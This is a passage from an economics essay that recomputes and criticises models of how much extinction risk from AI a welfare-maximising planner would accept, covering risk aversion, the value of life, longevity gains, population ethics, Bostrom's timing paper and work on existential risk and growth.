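So more curvature raises the risk worth taking. An American planner with any of the same three utility functions would leave the AI off. Someone who took the rule "more curvature means more caution" from the United States and applied it to a poorer country, using the American utility function, would get the direction of the effect wrong.

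Very rich people are the opposite case. Jones suggests in the SIEPR article that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so be more willing to gamble. On the same calibration, an entrepreneur with logarithmic utility who consumes 1,000 times the American average has a v of about 13 and a break-even hazard under 0.8% a year, compared with 1.67% for the average American. An appetite for risk at work might mean a low γ, but great wealth raises v, and the model doesn't show which matters more for a real founder.

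The original result could fail if the evidence that moved γ from 2 to 3 also lowered our estimate of v enough. In the first model, with a 1% hazard, v would have to fall from 6 to about 3.75 for the planner to run the AI as long as before. In the second model, it would have to fall to about 2. Errors that large are not absurd. The result is much more robust when γ moves from 1 to 2. Even with v at zero, a planner with γ at 2 would run the AI for only 24 years, well short of 40, and in the second model v would have to be below 0.1 to keep the cutoff at 36%.

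Growiec and Prettner's results show how much depends on v in practice. They also calculate the largest risk of immediate extinction that a planner would accept, but they fix utility differently: it is zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and there is no separate constant for matching the value of life. With AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a 45% risk if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.0028 as a probability, and redoing the calculation confirms that it means 0.28%.)

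The direction agrees with Jones, but the fall is thousands of times steeper. The reason is in the starting point. Working backwards from Growiec and Prettner's table, today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. On their formula a year of life is then worth 11 years of consumption if γ is 1, about 430 if γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 if γ is 2. No evidence on how people treat risks to their lives supports numbers like the last two. If v stays at 6 and everything else is as they have it, the three cutoffs are 59%, 16% and 8%:

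| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Value of life it implies | Cutoff with v held at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

The finding that the planner can tolerate "almost no extinction risk" when γ is 1.5 or 2 mostly reflects v. The correction changes the magnitude of the effect but not its sign.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a scenario in which AI is certain to kill everyone, but only after a known delay, and the planner asks how long the delay must be for the boom to be worth it. With the same growth and discount rates, the answer is 42 years if γ is 1 and 379 years if it is 2. Holding v at 6 reduces these delays to 34 and 85 years, so the planner with more curved utility still requires a longer delay. This result is a useful check because extinction comes after the benefits in this scenario, while in both of Jones's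 models it comes before them.

### Does faster growth justify more risk?

In the second model, faster growth with AI always justifies taking more risk, because it raises G1, and a higher G1 always raises the cutoff. In the first model, faster growth doesn't always justify more risk. The table compares the total risk the planner chooses to run in the first model, at a hazard of 1% a year, with the largest one-time risk the planner accepts in the second.

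| Growth with AI | First model, γ = 1 | First model, γ = 2 | Second model, γ = 1 | Second model, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 4.4% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.3% | 56% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 59% | 3.9% | 77% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 61% | 2.6% | 88% | 6.9% |

With γ at 2 in the first model, the risk worth taking rises until growth reaches about 17% a year and falls after that. Faster growth has two opposing effects on a planner who can switch the AI off. Each year of running the AI raises living standards more, which is a reason to run it longer, but the planner also reaches any given standard of living sooner and so spends less time exposed to the hazard. The first effect outweighs the second only while growth is below about 17%.

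Under logarithmic utility, the planner values extra consumption so much that the first effect always outweighs the second, and total risk keeps rising towards 63% as growth gets faster. When γ is above 1, the second effect eventually outweighs the first. With γ at 2, the planner facing 100% growth runs the AI for under three years and stops with consumption at 14 times today's level. At 10% growth, the same planner runs it for four and a half years and stops with consumption only 57% higher than today. An instant singularity would require almost no exposure, so total risk would shrink towards zero, whereas in the second model the planner facing a singularity accepts a risk of up to 7.1%.

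The two columns for γ = 2 differ partly because they measure different things. The cutoff is the most risk the planner would accept, while the total in the first model is the risk the planner chooses when it could take less. The most dangerous AI worth using has a hazard of g/v in the first model, which rises with growth, as the second model's cutoff does. So in both models faster growth makes the planner willing to use a more dangerous AI, but that doesn't mean the planner should take more risk in total.

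Which of these matters for policy depends on whether people could switch the AI off once it had made them rich enough, and on where the danger comes from. In the first model, the danger comes from each year of use, so getting rich quickly is safer than getting rich slowly. If the danger came from each step of progress instead, doubling the growth rate would also double the yearly hazard. The ratio g/δ would stay the same, and the planner would take the same total risk at every growth rate in the table.

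## How curved is utility, and what if the standard formula is wrong?

In Jones's second model, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable one-time risk from 36% to 4.9%, so good evidence on γ would narrow the range of acceptable risks a great deal. After decades of work, economists' estimates of γ still run from well below 1 to above 10, partly because economists study different kinds of behaviour and give the results the same name.

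### What the estimates measure

One way to estimate γ is from how people save. When interest rates rise, people who don't much mind uneven consumption spend less now and more later. The strength of this response is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which equals 1/γ under CRRA utility. Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, found no strong evidence in twentieth-century American data that the elasticity is above zero. That points to a very high γ, since even an elasticity of 0.1 means a γ of 10. *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption Revisited* later estimated the elasticity for twenty OECD countries. Its single-equation estimates were also small and imprecise, but its estimates from a system of equations were larger.

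Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, estimates γ from how people's working hours respond to wages. If wages rise by 1%, an hour of work buys 1% more, but the worker is also richer, so each dollar is worth about γ percent less to them. If γ were well above 1, people would cut their hours sharply whenever wages rose, and they don't. Across 33 sets of estimates, γ averages 0.71 and ranges from 0.15 to 1.78. The average rises to 0.97 if people value consumption more when they work more, by as much as data on job loss allow. Studies of insurance and asset markets give much higher values, and Chetty concludes that the standard theory can't explain people's choices in all these settings with one γ.

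The largest survey of the evidence is *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022). It collects 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing. The raw averages were 7.5 in economics journals and 45 in finance journals. Researchers tend not to publish estimates that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign, which inflates the averages about sevenfold. The corrected means are about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The published version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), keeps these figures. Modellers most often use 10, which many take from a 1985 paper that proposed it as an upper bound.

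Putting these values into Jones's second model, with 10% growth under AI, gives almost every possible answer:

| Evidence | γ | Largest one-time risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chetty, average | 0.71 | Anything short of certain extinction |
| Chetty, average with the job-loss adjustment | 0.97 | 41% |
| Elminejad and colleagues, economics | 1 | 36% |
| Chetty, highest estimate | 1.78 | 6.5% |
| Elminejad and colleagues, top of the finance range | 7 | 0.3% |

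### One number doing three jobs

Part of the disagreement may come from the formula, which uses one γ for attitudes to both risk and uneven consumption over time. When a planner adds up individual utilities, γ also measures aversion to inequality between people.

The third role has no effect in Jones's models because everyone in them consumes the same amount. Suppose instead that AI raises average consumption tenfold but all the gains go to a tenth of the population. With logarithmic utility, the risk worth taking for that one-off gain falls from 28% to 7%, and with γ at 2 it falls from 13% to 1.6%.

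To separate the first two jobs, economists mostly use a recursive formula that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced in 1989. It can be applied to extinction in two steps. First, replace each possible future with the constant level of consumption, C, that the planner would find equally good:

C = [D ∫ e^(−Dt) · c(t)^(1−η) dt]^(1/(1−η))

Here η is aversion to uneven consumption over time. The planner then chooses between a safe C and a gamble on a higher C, using the ordinary utility function with risk aversion γ and v = 6. The risk cutoff is 1 − u(C without AI)/u(C with AI).

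With Jones's growth rates of 2% and 10% and an η of 1, the safe future is as good as 2.7 times today's consumption for ever, and the AI future as good as 148 times. (At η = 1 the formula becomes an average of logarithms.) With η at 3, the two levels are only 1.7 and 3.3, because a planner who dislikes uneven consumption puts little value on being much richer later. The cutoffs are:

| Risk aversion, γ | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
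|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 14% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The diagonal, where γ and η are equal, reproduces Jones's results. More risk aversion (a higher γ) lowers the cutoff in every column. More aversion to uneven consumption (a higher η) lowers it when γ is 1 or 2 but raises it when γ is 3. When γ is 3, the planner is so close to the ceiling that ordinary growth alone provides nearly all the available gain. A higher η then makes ordinary growth less valuable, so AI has more to add.

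So evidence about risk matters most here, and evidence about saving, such as Hall's, matters mainly if risk aversion is near 1, which it may well be. Elminejad and colleagues warn that their economics average of 1 doesn't justify logarithmic utility, because an earlier meta-analysis by Havranek put the elasticity of substitution at about 1/3, which means an η of 3. With γ at 1 and η at 3, the cutoff is 9%. But the economist Philip Trammell describes the opposite pattern in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. People seem very averse to risk when they choose bonds over stocks, and much less averse to uneven consumption when they save. With γ at 3 and η at 1, the cutoff is 1%.

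The recursive formula also needs a value for extinction. Its usual form has no constant for the value of being alive, so a modeller might treat extinction as zero consumption. If γ were 1 or more, no benefit from AI would then justify even the smallest extinction risk.

### From ordinary gambles to a hundredfold rise

All of this evidence comes from moderate changes, such as a wage rise, a lost job or a portfolio that does badly. Curvature may be different for large changes, and *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* gives one reason. Many people have commitments that are costly to change, such as a house, so a moderate loss of income falls entirely on the rest of their spending. This makes them more averse to moderate changes in income than to large ones, so a γ estimated from moderate changes would be too high for a transformation of the whole economy.

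We can test how much the extrapolation matters by using utility functions whose curvature changes once consumption reaches ten times today's level and offering the planner one-off gains of different sizes. As before, v is 6.

| Utility function | Cutoff for a 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain | Infinite gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 throughout | 28% | 43% | 100% |
| γ = 1 up to tenfold, then 2 | 28% | 35% | 36% |
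| γ = 2 up to tenfold, then 1 | 13% | 16% | 100% |
| γ = 2 throughout | 13% | 14% | 14% |

A planner with the second utility function accepts about twice as much risk for a tenfold or hundredfold gain in consumption as a planner with the third, even though only the second function has a ceiling. Whether utility has a ceiling determines how much risk to accept only when the gain is infinite. For large finite gains, how quickly extra consumption loses value over the first tenfold increase matters more, and that part of the curve is at least close to incomes that some people already have.

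### Is there a ceiling at all?

The everyday argument for a ceiling on utility is that more of the same good eventually stops helping. An infinite supply of apples today would not make anyone infinitely happy. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) adds the example of Nathan Rothschild, who had enormous wealth but died in 1836 of an infection that no one could yet treat. A ceiling also avoids the singularity result that Jones finds unappealing.

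But Rothschild's death also suggests why the upper limit on utility might rise. Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would correctly find that utility levels off as people get more horses. But they would be wrong to conclude that nobody could ever live much better than a person with unlimited horses, because a middle-class American today probably does. Utility from any fixed set of goods may be limited, but new kinds of goods may keep raising the limit.

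In Trammell's formula, people spread their consumption over a range of products and get diminishing returns from each. Let λ be the size of that range relative to today's. With v set to 6, total utility becomes

λ · u(c/λ)

where u is the standard utility function. If consumption and the range of products both double, utility doubles, however large γ is. For a one-off tenfold gain in consumption, the cutoffs are:

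| Range of products | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% larger | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| Doubled | 61% | 56% | 54% |

A higher γ still lowers the cutoff, but the value of γ makes little difference once the range of products doubles. The new products have to be different in kind, though. A loaf of bread twice the usual size, to use Trammell's example, wouldn't count. The calculation also assumes that nobody would invent anything new without AI, so it overstates AI's benefits.

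Trammell and Jones try to measure whether the ceiling has been rising from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The value of a statistical life equals a person's remaining lifetime utility divided by the value to them of an extra dollar, and interest rates show how fast the value of an extra dollar is falling. Lifetime utility therefore grows at the growth rate of the value of a statistical life, plus the rate of time preference, minus the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, that is 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3% a year, which is nearly a sevenfold rise. With a fixed utility function that has a ceiling, the growth of consumption over that period gives only a doubling.

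That is some evidence for a rising ceiling, but it is fragile. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in their baseline, all the growth comes before 1980, and lifetime utility has since fallen by 0.5% a year despite the spread of the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone.

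New products also cast doubt on the growth rate used in Jones's models. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet. Performances grow by only 1% a year but take up a growing share of spending, so GDP growth falls towards 1%, even though everyone is better off than they would have been with food alone. An AI that produced 10% growth by making more of what we already have could therefore be worth less than one that produced 5% growth and many new kinds of goods.

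### More people instead of richer people

Diminishing returns apply to each person's consumption, but not to the number of people if the planner adds up everyone's utility, because a second person with a good life adds as much as the first. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, averaged across countries since 1960, 1% more people has added as much to welfare as nearly 3% more consumption per person. AI could make this effect much larger if digital minds have welfare and are cheap to copy. Doubling the population once, with consumption per person unchanged, would justify a 50% risk of extinction at any γ.

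The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) tests this by letting AI change the growth rate of the population. It uses Jones's inputs with γ at 2, no change in mortality and infinite consumption under AI. If the population grows 1% a year with or without AI, the cutoff is 7.1%. If AI raises population growth to 2%, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1% and the cutoff rises to 54%. At 3% growth, the discount rate reaches zero and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. A planner can therefore accept a large risk of extinction even when utility per person has a low ceiling.

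harsimony finds this unappealing and tries giving population diminishing returns too. The post's reported cutoffs are 52% when welfare rises in proportion to population, 36% when it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% with a still more curved formula. That looks like a smooth increase in caution, but the middle figure doesn't follow from the printed formula, which gives about 53% with the inputs above. It also depends on the units. harsimony sets today's population to 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the formula makes today's world worth no more than extinction. Counting the population as eight billion people instead lowers the cutoff from 53% to about 10%. The 8% figure comes from a version that does use today's population, so much of the apparent effect of curvature may be an effect of units.

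Whether larger populations should count is an ethical question. A planner who cares only about people already alive gains nothing from extra minds. Someone who does count digital minds also has to reconsider the zero welfare these models assign to human extinction, because a world where AI systems had replaced humanity might still contain much welfare.

### What survives a different formula

For a one-off gain in consumption, greater risk aversion makes the planner accept less risk, whether or not utility is CRRA. If two utility functions have the same v today and one is more curved at every level of consumption above today's, each extra dollar loses value faster under the more curved one. Any richer future is then worth less, so the planner accepts less risk to reach it. New products and larger populations weaken this effect but don't reverse it.

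The condition "at every level" matters because two of the functions in the table of large gains cross over. The one with γ at 2 up to tenfold and 1 after that makes the planner more cautious about a hundredfold gain than the other does, but far less cautious about an infinite one, so neither is more curved overall. The direction can also reverse when "more curvature" means more aversion to uneven consumption over time, as it does with γ at 3.

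The sharp break at γ = 1 is not robust. It comes from extending the CRRA utility formula to infinite consumption. With 10% growth, the cutoff falls smoothly even under CRRA utility, from 41% at γ = 0.97 to 35% at γ = 1.01. (The value 1 matters for a different reason in models of long-run survival, where a growing society decides how much safety to buy.) At ordinary growth rates, the cutoff still falls steeply as γ rises, and the best estimates of γ are spread across the range where it falls fastest.

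## Do longer lives or concern for the future reverse the result?

Growth is only one of the things AI might bring. In Jones's second model it can also cure diseases. Jones supposes that a successful AI halves ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest one-time risk the planner accepts then rises sharply:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity, half the mortality |
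|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24. A higher γ still lowers the cutoff in every column. But the main practical lesson of the model without medical gains, that a planner with γ at 2 or 3 refuses every risk above a few percent, no longer holds.

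### Trading years for years

Jones explains the jump by saying that mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption makes a year of life only a sixth more valuable, whereas doubling the number of years doubles their total value at any γ. Extinction takes away years of life, so the planner is weighing years gained against years lost, and the shape of the utility function hardly matters.

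We can see how little it matters by putting mortality into the cutoff formula. Let D₀ be the effective discount rate without AI and D₁ the rate with it. As before, G₀ and G₁ are what growth adds to the value of life. The cutoff is

P* = 1 − (D₁/D₀) · (v + G₀)/(v + G₁)

As γ rises without limit, G₀ and G₁ both shrink to zero, because extra consumption stops being worth anything. The cutoff then approaches

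(D₀ − D₁)/D₀

The cutoff is always at least the fall in mortality divided by the old effective discount rate, however curved utility is. In Jones's example this floor is 0.5/2, or 25%, which makes up most of the 29.0% and 26.5% in the table.

The floor depends on how much mortality falls and how soon. Cutting mortality from 1% to 0.9% gives a floor of 5%, about as much risk as the planner with γ at 2 would accept for 10% growth alone. Halving mortality immediately gives a floor of 25%, but this drops to 18% if the halving is delayed by 20 years and 11% if it is delayed by 50.

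The effect of curvature can also reverse. Suppose AI halves mortality but growth falls from 2% to 1% a year, perhaps because societies with few young people innovate less. The cutoff is then 21.3% if γ is 1, 23.8% if it is 2 and 24.4% if it is 3. More curvature raises the risk worth taking in this case because it makes the lost growth matter less. With Jones's inputs, this happens whenever growth with AI is below 1.5% a year, and the 25% is then an upper limit on the cutoff. Few people expect AI to slow growth, so the case is unlikely, but it shows that the rule "more curvature means more caution" assumes that AI's main advantage is higher consumption.

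### Does patience favour caution?

In Jones's singularity case without medical gains, someone who cares more about the distant future should accept less extinction risk. When the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% if γ is 3. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the cutoff does too.

With mortality halved, the same change raises the cutoff to 91%, from about 30% with γ at 2 and about 27% with γ at 3. The floor explains nearly all of this, since 0.5/0.55 is 91%. Without AI, the future is worth about 180 years of its current flow of welfare. With AI, the effective discount rate is 0.05%, so the future is worth 2,000 years, and a one-in-eleven chance of getting it is worth about as much as the future without AI.

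The next table varies the effective discount rate that applies without AI and keeps Jones's other inputs. In the last column, AI also lowers mortality by half a percentage point.

| Effective discount rate, D | γ = 1, 10% growth | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 2, singularity | γ = 2, 10% growth and lower mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
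| 5% | 20% | 5.7% | 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 13% | 6.3% |

Patience increases going up each column. Under logarithmic utility, more patience raises the cutoff, because the utility gap between 2% and 10% growth keeps widening and a patient planner gives more weight to later years, when the gap is larger. With γ at 2 and a singularity, more patience lowers the cutoff. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit on utility, so AI mostly improves the near future, to which a patient planner gives less weight.

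With γ at 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff peaks when D is about 4.8%. Very patient planners see little gain because ordinary growth catches up, and very impatient ones see little because even 10% growth takes time to make people rich. Between discount rates of 1% and 4.8%, where much of the public policy debate takes place, patience favours caution in this column. But if utility is logarithmic or AI lengthens lives, patience favours accepting more risk throughout the table. The direction of patience's effect is therefore not robust, even within a single model.

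### Longer lives or more people?

Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so one person who lives for 200 years counts the same as two who live for 100 each. Jones also keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and the planner values the medicine for this larger population. If the birth rate fell by the same half a percentage point as mortality, D would stay at 2% and the cutoff with γ at 2 would go back to 4.9%.

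Jones addresses this worry with an example of a world that lasts 10,000 years and has a million births a year. The population settles at 100 million with 1% mortality and at 200 million with 0.5%. With no discounting and bounded utility, the cutoff is close to one half. The result therefore doesn't need population growth to be permanently faster, but it does need a larger population. If births also halved, the population would stay at 100 million, and the planner would gain nothing from the longer lives.

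Most people would find that strange, since they want to live longer whether or not it makes the population larger. A person-affecting view, which counts only the welfare of people who already exist, fits this attitude better. The calculation then excludes future births, and D is the rate of time preference plus mortality. If both are 1%, D is again 2%, and Jones's cutoffs of 29.0% and 26.5% hold regardless of the birth rate.

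### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the person-affecting view to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom, a philosopher, had earlier argued for putting existential risk first because of the enormous number of possible future lives, but he sets those lives aside in this paper. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

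In the simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any P below 97.1%. This is the floor formula with no discounting and a far larger fall in mortality than Jones assumes.

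The number changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Largest risk that still raises expected welfare |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | 97% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to years of life | 93% |
| The same as the first row, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Discounted at 3%, and life after success is twice as good | 72% |
| An even chance that ordinary medicine achieves 1,400 years anyway | 49% |
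| 60 years after success | 33% |
| 60 years after success, and life is twice as good | 67% |

The first row and the last two are Bostrom's results, and the others follow from the paper's formulas and inputs. Bostrom includes diminishing returns to years of life because few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left. The curvature for years of life is 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics and much lower than most estimates for consumption. Applied to Jones's example, it lowers the 25% floor to 19%. So mortality gains are not subject to the diminishing returns to consumption, but years of life may have diminishing returns of their own. In the extreme case, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view and rejects, years beyond about 70 add almost no value, and longer lives would justify very little risk.

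Individuals would also choose differently from one another. If success adds only 20 years of life, someone with 10 years left gains from a launch at any risk below 67%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25%. Bostrom concludes that old, ill and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

Most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about when to launch, assuming that safety research lowers the risk over time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait without discounting is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Here, too, greater patience can either lengthen or shorten the wait. In the paper's tables, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait in this example from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after success is no better than life now. If it is twice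 as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. An impatient person cares less about centuries of extra life, which is a reason to wait, but also wants the better life to begin sooner.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that many living people care about future generations as well as how long and how well they themselves live. Bostrom's paper suggests that concern for others roughly cancels out, because grandparents want a safer launch for their grandchildren while the young want an earlier one for the old. But as Haggstrom points out, this covers only concern for people who are alive today. Haggstrom also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. No value of P* can resolve that objection, because it is about who has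 the right to decide.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit similarly argued that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thought it worth working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. Another commenter replied that the choice of ethical framework had already decided the answer. This is slightly overstated, because the figures in the table above range from 33% to 97% within one framework. But all of these figures are far above what the same people would accept if they also cared a great deal about humanity's survival.

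Other commenters questioned the list of outcomes. One argued that a botched attempt could leave many people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the 97% cutoff would fall to 49%. Another complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats longevity research without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates its chance of success, which matters because of the 49% in the table. The paper agrees that success in such research would favor waiting longer, and Bostrom added in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

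### Whose welfare counts

The different views are easiest to compare in one model, which here uses Jones's inputs with 10% growth and γ at 2, and has time preference, births and mortality all at 1% a year. In this comparison, an extinction-averse planner counts the welfare of people now alive and also places a separate fixed value on humanity's survival, equal to ten times the welfare that living people would have without AI.

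| View | No change in mortality | Mortality halves, births unchanged | Mortality halves, births fall to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting: people alive now | 4.9% | 29% | 29% |
| Total: everyone who ever lives | 3.5% | 52% | 3.5% |
| Extinction-averse | 0.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

A planner who switches from the person-affecting view to the total view becomes more cautious if AI doesn't change the size of the population, and much less cautious if AI makes it grow. So concern for future people is not by itself an argument for caution. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. The first and last columns show the same order, but the middle column shows the reverse.

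The extinction-averse planner is always more cautious than the person-affecting one, because the fixed value increases the loss from extinction without increasing the benefit from AI. The fixed value also removes the 25% floor, so the cutoff approaches zero as that value grows, regardless of how AI affects life expectancy.

Jones's caveat about counting deaths affects the numbers because the planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of people. This holds even when future generations count, since a population in the model that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller forever. Real populations can recover from such a loss but not from extinction, so even someone who only adds up welfare has a reason to treat the two differently.

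Bostrom's simple model has the same feature. In a footnote, Bostrom allows P to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. An AI that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would call that acceptable. Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and this example is a good reason to heed that caveat.

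Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk falls from Bostrom's 97% to 1% if humanity's survival is worth about 135,000 years of life for each person now alive. That is roughly 13 trillion lives of 80 years, or 100,000 years of births at today's rate. Someone who expects humanity to last that long without superintelligence, and gives those lives full weight, should refuse a risk of more than 1%. But this assumes that superintelligence wouldn't change the number of future lives. If it would greatly increase that number, or protect humanity from other causes of extinction, a planner who counts future people would accept more risk.

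## Does faster technological growth raise or lower the chance of catastrophe?

In the models so far, a planner who rejects AI faces only ordinary mortality, because nothing threatens humanity as a whole until someone adopts the dangerous technology. *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper with several versions since 2019, instead assumes a world that already has nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, so stagnation is risky too. It examines whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely in the long run. Every version leans towards "less likely", but the claim behind that answer has changed a good deal.

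### The 2019 version and its moderate parameters

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models an economy with two sectors. One makes consumer goods and the other makes safety goods, which include everything from pollution control to secure laboratories. The yearly hazard is

δ = constant × C^ε / H^β

where C is total consumption, H is total output of safety goods, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. If a growing economy always puts the same share of its effort into safety, C and H grow together. The hazard then falls towards zero if β is larger than ε and grows without limit if ε is larger.

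Aschenbrenner concentrates on the case where ε is moderately larger than β and γ is above 1. The hazard rises at first because a bigger economy is more dangerous. Later it falls because richer people value extra consumption less and move workers and scientists into safety. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings forward both the rise and the fall, and in the model it improves the odds of long-run survival. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) spread a popular version of the argument, in which getting rich sooner shrinks the area under the risk curve.

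The range that counts as moderate may be narrow. Catastrophe is unavoidable if (ε − β)/β exceeds a number that describes how much population growth raises productivity growth, which Aschenbrenner puts between 1/2 and 2 based on earlier research. The paper's illustration sets β at 0.3 and ε at 0.4. With that β, survival is possible only if ε is below 0.45 when the number is 1/2, or below 0.9 when it is 2. Nobody has data that could estimate ε so precisely. Aschenbrenner infers that ε is probably larger than β, since both the danger and the share of output spent on safety seem to have risen over the past century, and calls the case where catastrophe is unavoidable "surprisingly possible". The abstract of the next version, Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), still contains the phrase "with moderate parameters".

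An early review of the 2020 version, written with advice from Philip Trammell, who had supervised Aschenbrenner's work, sorted its conclusions by robustness:

| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between ε and β decides whether humanity can survive | Fragile | Both could change as technology matures, and people could switch to safer goods |
| Faster growth lowers long-run risk | Slightly less fragile | It might not survive a different hazard formula |
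| Richer people would choose to spend more on protecting their future | Robust | Extra consumption loses value as people get richer |
| A dangerous period followed by safety needs no long list of special assumptions | Robust | One simple model is enough to show it |
| If growth is unstoppable and its effect on risk never changes sign, we may as well speed it up | Robust | If the effect is bad, catastrophe is coming anyway |

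Another conclusion the review counted as robust is that adjusting safety spending over time, instead of fixing its share, can affect survival. Most of the robust conclusions are weak claims about what people would want or what could happen.

The last row of the table is the exception, but it doesn't account for when the catastrophe happens. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and technology makes it grow by 2% a year forever. Humanity is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it has an even chance of lasting 135 years. If technology advances twice as fast, that falls to 84 years. Speeding up therefore has a downside for anyone who cares about more than whether humanity survives indefinitely.

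### Passing through dangerous levels faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a much simpler model that has no economics in it. The hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. This is state risk, the danger of being at a given level, as opposed to transition risk, the danger of the step to a new one. Cumulative risk X is then

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

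and the chance of survival is e^(−X). The first integral adds up the hazard over time. The second adds it up over levels of technology, where Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. Faster progress shortens that time and leaves δ(A) unchanged, so it can't raise X.

Acceleration lowers X if X is finite. If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves it infinite, but a permanent one may make it finite. This is the paper's strongest result about the direction of an effect, because the proof holds whether the hazard δ(A) rises, falls or zigzags as technology advances.

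A technology might develop in three stages, with a hazard of 0.1% a year in the early stage, 0.5% in the middle and 0.1% in the late, and no danger after that. If each stage lasts 20 years, the cumulative risk is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.14, which gives a 13% chance of catastrophe. If each stage lasts 10 years, the cumulative risk is 0.07 and the chance of catastrophe is about 7%.

People living through the faster version might well think the speed was endangering them, because between years 10 and 20 they face a hazard five times as high as at the slower pace. The faster path also has the higher running total until year 30, when both totals reach 0.07. Someone who cares only about the next 20 years should therefore want slower progress, even though faster progress is safer over the next few centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also said, in slides they presented in January 2025, that concern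 for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

The result holds only if technology moves through the levels faster and then stays ahead of its old schedule. If society enters the middle stage five years early but leaves it on the original date, it spends five extra years at an annual risk of 0.5% instead of 0.1%, which adds 0.02 to the total.

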